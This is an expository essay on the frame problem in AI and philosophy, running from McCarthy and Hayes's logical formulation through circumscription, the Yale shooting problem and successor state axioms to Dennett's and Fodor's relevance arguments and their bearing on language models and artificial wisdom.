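# The frame problem, relevance realization and judgment in AI

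## Three questions that share the name "frame problem"

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, the frame problem is the problem of how a reasoner can work out what an action changes, or what a decision depends on, without going through everything that makes no difference. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969 as a technical question about describing change in formal logic. Philosophers then used the name for a wider problem, and it now covers at least three questions that are easy to confuse.

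An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* is enough to tell the three questions apart. A robot has to take a teacup from a cupboard. Its memory holds many facts, including where the cup is, how warm the room is, today's date, the colour of the teapot and the position of its own arms. When the robot takes the cup out, it needs to update the cup's location but not the room temperature, which hasn't changed. If somebody left a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, although the robot's task had nothing to do with spoons.

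The logical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without also stating everything it leaves unchanged. A formula might state that once the robot has taken the cup, the cup is in its hand. A human reader would assume that the room stays at the same temperature, but this doesn't follow in classical logic, because the formula is compatible with a world in which taking the cup heats the room. Logicians can add a statement, called a frame axiom, for each property that an action leaves unchanged, such as the room's temperature or the teapot's colour. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so the number of frame axioms is nearly the number of actions multiplied by the number of properties. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000 of them. Logicians have since found much shorter ways to state what stays the same, and the encyclopedia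 describes the logical problem as more or less solved.

The computational frame problem is how to compute an action's consequences without working through everything the action leaves unchanged. A robot with anything like a person's stock of knowledge cannot check every entry each time a motor turns. Most programs of this type use a shortcut that the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to revise the entries the action directly concerns and leave the rest alone. This takes little computation and mostly works. In the teacup case, the program would update the cup's location and the cupboard's contents and then stop, even though its entry for the spoon is now false.

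The remaining question, the epistemological frame problem, is how a reasoner can find what is relevant when anything it knows might be relevant. The spoon is an easy case, since a programmer who thought of it could add a rule that contents move with their containers. The hard cases are those no programmer thought of. To handle them, the robot's program would have to determine when it can safely treat its revisions as complete and assume that the rest of the world is unchanged.

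### Why an answer to one is not an answer to the others

Suppose the logical problem is solved, and the robot's designers have a compact rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. A machine could still take a long time to apply the rule. The rule also gives the right answer about the spoon only if somebody has supplied the contrary evidence, here the fact about contents and containers.

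Speed does not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with web search. A search engine can find, in a fraction of a second, every page among several billion that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". A process can therefore draw on an enormous store of information and still run quickly. But the index provides no reason to look up those two words for the task at hand.

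More knowledge doesn't help by itself either, which matters a good deal for systems trained on most of the public internet. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines an agent that has the correct probability for every effect of everything it might do. The agent would still need some way to pick out the probability that ought to stop it. Dennett writes that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs" unless its design brings up the right knowledge at the right time.

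Conversely, people can handle change in practice without a formal logic of it. People who make tea cope with spoons in cups, though hardly any of them have such a logic.

Writers on the subject have complained about the shared name for decades. Dennett reported that AI researchers disagreed about usage. Some kept the term for the narrow problem of representation, while others applied it to what Hayes called "the whole pudding". Dennett preferred the broad use because a solution to the narrow problem might only move the real difficulty elsewhere. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, called the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version the "loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all". Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, separates a narrow problem about logic from a generalized one about designing a machine that uses information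 competently.

The ambiguity persists in research on language models. *ProRAC* (2025) presents a method for using a language model to work out how actions change a situation, and classifies the mistakes that models make. Some models lose track of an object's state, which the paper links to the frame problem. Others overlook an action's indirect effects, such as leaving the spoon behind, which AI researchers call the ramification problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) instead uses Dennett's reading, in which the issue is selecting what matters, and presents the problem to models in an ordinary-language prompt. A model could do well on either exercise and badly on the other, so readers need to know which problem was tested to interpret a claim that a model has "passed the frame problem".

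### Why "consider only what is relevant" does not help

An obvious reply to the epistemological problem is that only a few features of a situation bear on any given action, so the robot should consider only those.

The teacup example shows that the advice to consider only what is relevant restates the problem, because relevance depends on the robot's task. When the robot takes the cup out, the relevant fact may be that it can now fill the cup from the teapot, if its job is to make tea, or that the shelf under the cup is now clear, if its job is to clean the cupboard. The arm makes the same movement in both cases, so a designer cannot attach a fixed list of relevant facts to the action "take the cup".

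The designer might attach a separate list to the action for each context, such as one for tea and another for cleaning. But the robot would then need a way to tell which context it is in from features of the scene, only some of which are relevant. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, makes the same objection to stored rules of thumb. A rule that picks out relevant information is useful only if the system applies it on the right occasion, and a further rule for choosing among rules would itself have to be chosen. He adds a point from the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson. A system cannot retrieve each item and then decide whether it is relevant, because it is trying to avoid retrieving everything, yet it is hard to see how it could assess an item it has not retrieved.

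None of this causes much trouble when the designer can list every context in advance, as in chess or the simplified worlds in which early AI programs ran. For a kitchen, even a complete list would soon be out of date.

The argument does not show that finding what is relevant is impossible, since people do it all day, though with plenty of mistakes. Sperber and Wilson grant that a mind cannot know in advance what will be relevant, and ask how it can have expectations of relevance that are at least not arbitrary. That seems a better question than how to guarantee that nothing relevant has been missed, since no human can guarantee that.

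### Language models, judgment and wisdom

Most of these arguments were about machines that store facts as separate sentences and reason over them by rule. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work differently. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how engineers make one. They start with an artificial neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. They train it on a vast body of text and code to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), changing the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training, on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked, makes it useful.

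Nobody writes frame axioms for such a system or gives it a list of what matters when making tea. Whether the frame problem applies to it depends partly on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the epistemological problem as one about capturing relevance in sentence-like representations. A neural network might fall outside that definition, though the encyclopedia notes that some philosophers think the problem arises for networks too. Wheeler defines the problem as the difficulty of explaining how any "non-magical" system is sensitive to what is relevant in its context. That definition covers brains, robots and language models, and is more useful for asking what these systems can do.

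So the first of two questions to answer is whether language models have solved the frame problem in practice. The other concerns wisdom.

Judgment here means reaching a good decision in a case that no rule settles. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve, for example because the values at stake share no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. One of its examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. She has no rule of cardiology to follow here, so she has to notice that the history matters and that her colleague knows it better.

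Psychologists usually study wisdom by breaking it into a list of separately measurable traits, called a trait decomposition. The Wise Reasoning Model, one of several theories that Johnson and colleagues compare, lists intellectual humility, perspective-taking, the integration of perspectives, and flexibility. The Berlin Wisdom Model has a different list, which includes factual knowledge about life and the management of uncertainty. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026) applies this approach to AI. It proposes scoring artificial systems on a profile of components, treating each as a distinct requirement because they are not interchangeable signs of one underlying trait.

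Daphne could have every trait on such a list and still fail her patient if it never occurred to her to ask about the history. This possibility raises the second question, which is whether trait decompositions of wisdom leave out the ability to judge relevance. It is only a suspicion so far that they do. Johnson and colleagues include "context adaptability" among the processes they associate with wise people. They mean the ability to identify what makes one situation comparable to another or distinct from it, which is close to judging relevance.

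### What "solved in practice" could mean

People who say that language models have solved the frame problem and people who deny it may well be judging the same behaviour by different standards. Three standards worth distinguishing are reliability, responsiveness and open-endedness.

To be reliable, a system only has to be usually right on ordinary cases. If someone tells a chatbot that the robot took out the cup with the spoon in it and asks where the spoon is, the chatbot answers correctly, as it does for most questions of that sort. It would be unfair to demand perfection. Dennett notes that intelligent people overlook large and, in retrospect, obvious flaws in their plans, and he wants an intelligent agent's expectations to be "reliable but not foolproof". Reliability is also enough for many purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that AI researchers in the logical tradition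 who only want better and more useful programs can ignore the philosophers' objections, and so can a company that wants a chatbot to handle its refunds.

But a system can be right for the wrong reasons. Responsiveness asks that the answer depend on the relevant fact itself and not on some cue that usually accompanies it. A grammatical test that Millière and Buckner describe makes the difference concrete. Researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The relevant fact is that the subject, "keys", is plural. The misleading cue is the noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", which is singular. In a great many sentences the nearest noun is the subject, so a model that relied on the cue would look competent until somebody built a sentence that pulled the two apart. (Modern models do well on such sentences, so responsiveness is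 not out of their reach in principle.)

Dennett had proposed the same kind of check for agents in general. He says we satisfy ourselves that someone making a midnight snack is acting intelligently by asking what they would have done if told that the turkey was poisoned or the plate dirty. With the teacup, one would move the spoon from inside the cup to beside it and see whether the answer changes, then change the colour of the cup and see whether the answer stays the same. Millière and Buckner warn that a system can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability under study.

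Miracchi would require more than this. On her view, an intelligent agent responds to what things mean, whereas a computational process responds only to formal features that stand in for meaning, which is why AI systems break so easily outside narrow conditions. Her example is the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you do not arrive empty-handed. The invitation may come by email or across a corridor, in many phrasings, and wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child would all satisfy the rule. If she is right, no purely computational system could be responsive in the fullest sense. Behavioural tests probably cannot settle that, but they can show whether a system's decision tracks the invitation however it is phrased, which is all that responsiveness requires as a standard for language models.

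The question of open-endedness is whether a system can find what matters in situations nobody has framed beforehand. Wheeler draws a corresponding distinction between acting fluidly within a context and doing so in a world where new contexts keep turning up and nobody can say how many there are. A tea-making robot might handle familiar hazards such as spoons, saucers and chipped rims perfectly, then find a neighbour's heart tablets in the cup. Its task doesn't cover medicine, but a person would stop and probably ask whose they were.

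This is the hardest of the standards to test. Whoever writes a test question chooses which facts to mention, and so does part of the framing the test is supposed to measure. Training data also complicates testing. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that language models succeed on cases close enough to their training examples and become unreliable beyond them. With trillions of words of training text, it is seldom obvious whether a new question is close enough to those examples.

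## 1969 to the 1990s: describing change in logic

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem while trying to prove that a person who looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and dials it will end up in conversation with the friend. The proof failed because their premises did not rule out that the caller's telephone vanished during the search, or that the friend left home. They had to add an assumption that looking up a number affects neither the caller's telephone nor the friend's whereabouts, and they saw that a longer series of actions would require a great many such assumptions.

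McCarthy and Hayes were using the situation calculus, a notation for describing change in formal logic. In their original version, a situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could write out a whole situation, so the user states a few facts about one and deduces others. A fluent is a property that can differ from one situation to another, such as the colour of a box or whether it is raining in a given place. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, notes that McCarthy borrowed the word from Isaac Newton. Actions lead from one situation to the next. In the notation that later became standard, do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.

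### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the problem from just two actions. An object, A, starts out red and in the house. Two formulas describe what painting and moving do:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Somebody paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. The painting formula implies that A is blue after the painting, and the moving formula implies that A is in the garden after the move. Any human reader would add that A is still blue, but this doesn't follow from the formulas, just as the steady room temperature didn't follow in the teacup case. Both formulas are also true in a world where objects turn green when people carry them outdoors.

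Two frame axioms repair the proof. One states that moving an object does not change its colour, and the other that painting an object does not change its position.

Every pair of an action and a fluent it doesn't change needs a frame axiom. Suppose a robot has 100 actions and 500 fluents, and each action changes three fluents. Then 300 of the 50,000 pairs are effects, and the other 49,700 need frame axioms. Soutchanski gives a worst-case figure twice as high because he counts one axiom for a true fluent staying true and another for a false fluent staying false.

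Many of these axioms are absurd to write. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their course slides that picking things up, opening a door and using the phone all leave an object's colour unchanged, and Soutchanski adds electing a new prime minister. The designer has to think of every axiom, since a single omission can block a proof. The program has to reason with all of them. For each new action, the designer has to go through all 500 fluents again.

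### A rule with exceptions nobody has listed

The designer would like to write a single rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Logicians call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion.

Suppose the designer writes that moving an object never changes its colour, and later remembers that somebody might move an object into a pot of paint. If the designer adds a formula saying that the paint changes the object's colour, the old conclusion still follows, and the two contradict each other. The designer could write the exception into the rule, so that an object keeps its colour unless it lands in paint. But then nobody can apply the rule to an object without first proving that it did not land in paint, and also ruling out bleach, fire and anything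 else that might change its colour, including things the designer has not thought of.

People often draw conclusions that they withdraw when they learn more. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of someone who usually meets an advisor on Thursday afternoons. This person expects a meeting next Thursday without proof that next Thursday is typical, and drops the expectation on learning that the advisor will be out of town. A logic that allows such withdrawals is called non-monotonic. Philosophers had studied this kind of reasoning since at least the 1950s. According to *Defeasible Reasoning*, AI researchers, unaware of the philosophical work, rediscovered it in the early 1980s because they were trying to solve the frame problem.

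McCarthy developed circumscription. The designer introduces a predicate AB, short for "abnormal", and writes inertia as the rule that a fluent holds after an event if it held before and is not abnormal with respect to that event. This rule alone doesn't establish that any fluent persists, since nothing implies that any particular fluent is not abnormal. Circumscription adds the assumption that as little is abnormal as the axioms allow.

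To make that precise, logicians use models. A model is a complete way things could be that makes all the axioms true. It is minimal if no other model lacks some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. A conclusion follows from the circumscribed theory if it is true in every minimal model. In the painted object example, no axiom forces an abnormality about A's colour during the move, so A is blue in every minimal model, as it should be.

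McCarthy hoped the method would also handle a world of blocks that a robot could move and paint. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the method failed there because the theory had unintended minimal models. Hanks and McDermott, then at Yale, proved the same point with a much simpler example.

### The Yale shooting problem

The example has a gun and a person, whom later writers call Fred. Hanks and McDermott give four axioms:

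- Fred is alive at the start.
- The gun is loaded after anyone loads it.
- If somebody shoots Fred with a loaded gun, he is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his staying alive.
- A fluent that holds before an event, and is not abnormal with respect to it, holds afterwards.

Somebody loads a gun, waits and shoots at Fred. No axiom makes waiting abnormal with respect to anything, so the gun should still be loaded and Fred should die. But the theory has two minimal models, and Fred dies in only one of them.

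| | Fred dies | Fred survives |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The only abnormality | The shot ends Fred's life | The wait unloads the gun |

We can build the model in which Fred dies by working forward in time and assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it. Loading the gun leaves Fred alive, and waiting leaves him alive and the gun loaded. The axioms then require the shot to kill him, and his death is the only abnormality in the model.

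The model in which Fred survives comes from reasoning backwards from the shot. If the shot is not abnormal with respect to Fred's staying alive, then by the shooting axiom the gun was not loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, even though nothing in the story unloads it. By the inertia axiom, that can happen only if the wait was abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded.

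Circumscription does not rule out this second story, however silly it seems, because it compares models only by their sets of abnormalities. Each of these two models has exactly one abnormality, and neither set contains the other. No model has fewer, because either the gun stays loaded and the shot is abnormal, or the gun becomes unloaded and the wait is abnormal. Both models are therefore minimal, and it follows only that Fred is either alive or dead at the end.

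Sometimes a logic should leave a question open. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, it seems correct to draw no conclusion about whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. In the gun example, however, everybody knows which model is right.

Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in two other non-monotonic logics, one by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter and one of McDermott's own. The intended model differs from the other in that its abnormality comes as late as possible, but none of these logics could express that difference. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham called this property chronological minimality, and he and others soon designed logics that could express it.

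Hanks and McDermott object that chronological minimality is not right in every case. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, they observe, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also argue that once a designer has to work out separately which models to prefer, that preference is the real theory, and the circumscription axioms are "hopefully harmless decorations". This complaint is fair, because circumscription was supposed to explain why people expect Fred to die, and logicians now had to consult that expectation to pick the right version of circumscription.

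### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs no special logic. Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert had worked along similar lines. For each fluent, the designer lists everything that can change it, instead of listing what each action leaves unchanged. Suppose that painting is the only thing that changes an object's colour. Then if nobody has painted A, its colour is the same as before. This one statement about the causes of colour change replaces all the frame axioms about colour.

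The general form, a successor state axiom, is:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

The left side means that fluent F is true after action a. The sign ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". γ⁺ (gamma plus) covers all the ways an action can make F true, and γ⁻ (gamma minus) covers all the ways an action can make it false. So F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

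In Brachman and Levesque's example, dropping a fragile object breaks it, and repairing an object makes it unbroken. For the fluent "the cup is broken", γ⁺ is "a is dropping the cup, and the cup is fragile", while γ⁻ is "a is repairing the cup". After any other action, the cup is broken only if it was broken before.

For "A is blue", γ⁺ is "a is the action of painting A blue" and γ⁻ is "a is the action of painting A some other colour". When somebody paints A blue, γ⁺ is true and A is blue. When somebody then moves A to the garden, γ⁺ is false. But A was already blue, and moving it is not painting it another colour, so the part in brackets is true and A is still blue. This conclusion does not follow from the two original formulas, but it follows from the axiom in classical logic. The saving comes from the variable a, which ranges over every action, so the same axiom also covers unrelated actions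 such as opening a door.

The gun is not a problem either. Waiting is not one of the actions that unload a gun, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and Fred dies.

The robot with 100 actions and 500 fluents now needs 500 successor state axioms, one per fluent. It also needs 100 precondition axioms, one per action, to state when each action is possible. For example, a robot can put one block on another only if nothing is on top of either. That makes 600 axioms, compared with nearly 50,000 for the frame axioms alone. Soutchanski's count excludes the axioms stating that differently named actions are different actions, of which there would be about 5,000 here. The designer needs these axioms because "moving A" might otherwise be another name for painting it red, but they all have the same form, so a program can generate them from the list of names.

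The method relies on what Soutchanski calls the causal completeness assumption, that the designer has listed every way each fluent can change. The designer still faces the open-ended exceptions that classical logic could not handle, but must now settle them before writing the axiom and rewrite it on discovering a new one. Schubert discusses this objection using the example of a wall's colour. In a simple world only painting and wallpapering change it, but in a richer one so do spraying, tiling, panelling and perhaps decay. He accepts the point but does not think it counts against the approach.

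The basic method also covers only actions with a definite result, which excludes tossing a coin. Actions happen one at a time and have no duration, and the designer must write out their indirect effects beforehand. Reiter acknowledged such limits in the title of his paper by adding "(sometimes)" after "a simple solution". Researchers have since extended the approach to time and continuous change.

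### Sleeping dogs

A program can be slow even if its list of axioms is short. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) credits successor state axioms with solving the representational frame problem, but distinguishes an inferential frame problem that remains. This is essentially the computational frame problem. To fully describe the world after the robot moves A, a program has to apply all 500 successor state axioms, and nearly all of them will yield no change.

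The sleeping dog strategy avoids this work. When the robot moves A, the program overwrites the entry for A's position in its memory and leaves the other 499 entries unchanged. STRIPS, a planning program of the early 1970s, worked this way. Each action came with a list of facts to delete and a list to add.

McCarthy and Hayes had sketched something similar in 1969. They proposed attaching fluents to a "frame", stating which of them an action changes, and presuming the others unchanged. They compared this to an assignment statement in a programming language, which gives one variable a new value and leaves the rest unchanged.

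A program that has to answer only one question can also work backwards, by a procedure that Soutchanski calls regression. To find out whether A is blue after twenty actions, the program uses the successor state axiom for A's colour to turn the question into one about the situation after nineteen actions. It repeats this step until it reaches the initial situation, where it can look up the answer. The program has to go through all twenty actions, but it never has to compute where A was.

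Both methods depend on a correct list of effects. If the list for taking the cup omits the spoon, both regression and overwriting give the wrong result for the spoon.

### Indirect effects and unexpected obstacles

The spoon illustrates the ramification problem, which is how to handle an action's indirect effects without listing them for every action. It would be tedious to write the rule about contents and containers into the axioms for every object that might end up in a cup.

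Listing every cause of change for each fluent would be impractical in a complicated machine. Lifschitz describes the RCS Advisor, a program published in 2001 for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space after several parts of its control system had failed. The program specifies only that flipping a switch changes the state of the switch, and derives the further effects from rules describing the system. Such two-step descriptions do not fit easily with a method that requires a complete list of causes.

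The authors instead used an older idea, Reiter's frame default of 1980. Under this default, if a property holds before an action and one can consistently assume that it still holds afterward, one may conclude that it does. Suppose Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob goes in. One can consistently assume that Alice is still inside and Carol is still outside, so one may conclude both. The default does not apply to Bob's being outside, because assuming that he is still there would be inconsistent with his having gone in.

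After the Yale shooting paper, many researchers doubted that default rules could solve the frame problem. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested default rules about abnormality, not the frame default. In 1987 other researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already did a form of default reasoning, because it treats any statement it fails to prove as false. More powerful programs later made the frame default practical. In the RCS Advisor, a version of this default states that a wire keeps its signal from one moment to the next unless the program can derive that it doesn't.

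The qualification problem concerns whether an action will work at all. In McCarthy and Hayes's example, a caller with a telephone and a directory may still fail because the page is missing, somebody has inked out the number, the company misprinted it or the system is out of order, and they could keep adding difficulties indefinitely. They suggested a rule that dialling the number "normally" leads to a conversation, but warned that the idea might prove useless. Reiter's precondition axioms largely set the problem aside. Soutchanski describes the approach as ignoring the minor qualifications and assuming that the designer has stated all the preconditions.

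### Who chooses the fluents

A full solution to the logical frame problem must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that several solutions are now adequate for AI research in logic, citing Lifschitz's 2015 article and a 1997 book by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. That seems right for the problem as the logicians posed it.

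But all of these solutions start from a list of fluents that somebody has already drawn up, and inertia is a sensible assumption only for some lists. If the designer records each object's distance from the robot's hand instead of its place in the kitchen, every movement of the arm changes the entry for nearly every object, and the presumption that things stay the same is usually wrong. According to the encyclopedia, the law of inertia is justified only given the right choice of objects and predicates. Fodor made this point against the sleeping dog strategy, using a deliberately perverse property he invented.

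McCarthy and Hayes had touched on this choice in 1969. They imagined two Martians observing people in a room. One Martian sees interacting people, while the other treats all the heads as one system and all the bodies as another. When the meeting breaks up, the first Martian can point out that each head leaves with its own body. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that there are very probably objective reasons to prefer our customary way of dividing the world into people and things.

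A designer has to decide which people, things and properties a particular robot must keep track of. Engineers could list the Space Shuttle's switches and wires because they had built them. But someone designing a kitchen robot could write 600 true axioms without thinking of spoons, and the robot would then have no entry for a spoon in a cup.

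## 1978 to 1992: Dennett, Fodor and Dreyfus turn it into a problem about relevance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett's 1978 book *Brainstorms* contains the first significant mention of the frame problem by a philosopher. Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts, so that they stay "roughly faithful to the world". Five years later Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has started on some course of action. Both questions concern a thinker that has far more beliefs than it can check, and neither is stated in terms of frame axioms or any other part of formal logic.

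### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett made the wider problem famous with a story at the start of his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 has to look after itself. Its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key, and plans to get the battery out by pulling out the wagon it sits on. This works, but the bomb is on the wagon too and comes out with the battery.

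R1's memory contained the fact that the bomb was on the wagon, but its program never combined that fact with the plan. Like the spoon in the teacup, this example shows the weakness of assuming that an action changes only what its definition lists. Dennett points out that a snack-making robot built on that assumption would carry a plate of turkey to the table and still record the turkey as being in the kitchen, because nobody had specified that the turkey moves with its plate. A designer can patch the definition of "carry" or "plate", but doing so creates other problems.

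The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb explodes. All its conclusions are true. Exhaustive deduction can work if the world is bare enough, as it did for an early version of Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI. But in an ordinary room, a plan has endless true consequences, and their truth gives a program no reason to derive one before another.

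The last robot, R2D1, is designed to tag each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its project. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant and adding each new one to a list, and the bomb goes off again.

Even if R2D1's test for relevance is perfectly accurate, its program has to derive each implication before testing it, so R2D1 does all of R1D1's work plus the testing. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on why systems of logical axioms tend to have this problem. Adding an axiom never removes a conclusion, so a system given axioms about relevance can still prove all the useless theorems, and can now also prove that they are useless. A faster computer would get through more implications before the explosion, but there would always be more to check.

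Dennett concludes that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows and work with a well-chosen part of it. The robot cannot choose that part by going through everything it knows.

### Why Dennett thought the problem was new

Dennett called the frame problem "a new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers could have noticed but did not. He thought they missed it because they took the meanings of ideas for granted.

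Dennett gives the example of a child who is spanked each time she reaches for the cookie jar and soon stops reaching. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have said that she refrains because the idea of reaching for a cookie now leads by association to the idea of a spanking, and then to the idea of pain. This explanation seems complete only because the reader knows what pain means and supplies the sensible effect. It doesn't explain why the idea of pain stops her hand instead of making her recite a poem or remember her fifth birthday. Dennett compares philosophers who explain behavior this way to people who explain how a magician saws a lady in half by saying that he only appears to do it. Anyone building such a child would have to design internal states whose effects suit their meanings.

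AI researchers could not skip this step, because a computer starts with no knowledge of the world. When people fetch a midnight snack, they take for granted that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar can't also spread the mayonnaise. A programmer has to give the machine such facts in a format that lets it use the right ones within seconds. Dennett therefore thought that everyone faced the problem, and he credited AI with discovering it.

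In 1991 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction, Hume's question of what justifies us in expecting the future to go one way and not another. Dennett had already given a reason to doubt this. The robot R1D1 in his essay has the right probability for everything. It puts the chance that the wagon's wheels will make an audible noise at 0.7864, the chance that there will be no live elephants in the room at 0.999996, and the chance that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon at 0.997. Solving the problem of induction could not improve these figures, and the robot would still have to find the one about the bomb. Sorting them by probability would not help it do that, because the figure for the elephants is higher.

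### Stereotypes and cognitive wheels

AI researchers already had some methods for getting a program to ignore things. Dennett retells McCarthy's example of someone who hears the puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-person boat, and suggests walking to a bridge upstream. He suggests a helicopter when told there is no bridge, and when shown the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Most people ignore such possibilities by assuming that other things are equal. Dennett observes that this phrase is useful only because nobody has to say which other things, or what counts as equal. The non-monotonic logics of the 1980s were attempts to give computers the same ability.

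Minsky and Roger Schank instead stored stereotypes of common situations, which Minsky called frames (the word has no special connection with the frame problem) and Schank called scripts. A program with a script for making sandwiches would assume that a kitchen had its normal features and check only for certain exceptions. Dennett grants that such programs often behave quite naturally. But when events depart from the stereotype in a way the designer did not foresee, the program continues its routine anyway, much as some insects repeat a fixed routine after it has stopped making sense. The designer has tried to solve the agent's frame problems in advance, and the agent cannot solve any that the designer left unsolved.

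Dennett also worried that AI was producing what he called "cognitive wheels", designs for parts of thinking that are "profoundly unbiological" however well they work as engineering. He chose the name because wheels are excellent technology but no large animal has them, probably because it is hard to pass blood and nerve signals across a joint that keeps turning. He suspected that every proposal at the time for dealing with the frame problem was a cognitive wheel. Even if a robot someday used circumscription to get around a real kitchen, he doubted that the steps of its program would correspond to anything in a human brain.

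He admitted that the idea was vague, and he allowed that McCarthy's formal work might clarify what any mind has to achieve, whatever it is made of. The idea separates building a machine that copes with relevance from explaining how people cope with it. An engineer could do the first without the second, so the idea is no objection to building such a robot.

### Fodor's argument against computational theories of thought

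Fodor came to the frame problem from a theory of how the mind is organised, which he set out in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and summarised in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985). On this theory, perception is the work of modules, which are computational systems with access to only part of what a person knows. Fodor calls this limit informational encapsulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists it among nine features he thought typical of modules. His shortest argument for it comes from visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them.

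Thinking, by contrast, is "paradigmatically unencapsulated". A chess player's move can depend on the position, on what the opponent probably expects, and on whether the player would rather let a nephew win. Fodor complained that cognitive scientists had missed this by trying to explain thought with scripts, frames and special-purpose rules of thumb, which he dismissed as "jumped-up habits".

Fodor used two technical terms to describe how people form beliefs. Reasoning is isotropic if any belief may bear on any other. Tree rings, for example, turned out to be evidence about storms on the sun, because particles from the sun affect the carbon that trees take in. Reasoning is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for a belief depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as how simple it is. Suppose somebody finds heart tablets in a teacup and wonders whether the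 neighbour left them there. That belief is a simple explanation if the neighbour has a key and takes heart medicine, but it needs extra assumptions if the neighbour has been in Spain for a month.

Fodor developed his argument in the 1983 book, in a 1987 essay called "Modules, Frames, Fridgeons, Sleeping Dogs, and the Music of the Spheres", and in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). It can be put in five steps:

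1. Fixing a belief, which means coming to accept or reject it, is isotropic.
2. Fixing a belief is also Quinean.
3. A classical computation operates on a representation only according to its local form, meaning the symbols it contains and their arrangement.
4. The effect of a belief on the simplicity of a whole belief system is not part of the local form of the sentence that represents it.
5. So classical computation cannot explain how people fix beliefs.

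Ludwig and Schneider (2008) state the assumption about local form more exactly. On the classical theory, a mental representation's properties can matter to thinking only if a computation can detect them from the representation's intrinsic form, without regard to its relations to anything else. A program can tell from form alone that "the cup is red and the spoon is wet" implies "the cup is red", but it can't tell from the form of "the neighbour left the tablets" whether accepting that sentence would simplify or complicate the rest of what it has stored.

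A defender of the classical theory could let computations respond to relations between representations as well. Fodor considered this and replied that such computations are incompatible with the architecture of a classical computer. The defender could instead treat the entire belief system as a single representation, so that its simplicity becomes part of its form. But then the program would have to process everything it has stored each time it fixed a belief, and it would end up like R1D1.

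The two properties in Fodor's argument cause different difficulties. Because belief fixation is isotropic, a program has to find the few relevant items in a store where any item might be relevant. Ludwig and Schneider treat this relevance problem separately from the argument about global properties such as simplicity. Isotropy alone doesn't establish that a computer can't find the relevant items, as web search shows. Fodor needs the claim that belief fixation is Quinean to reach his conclusion.

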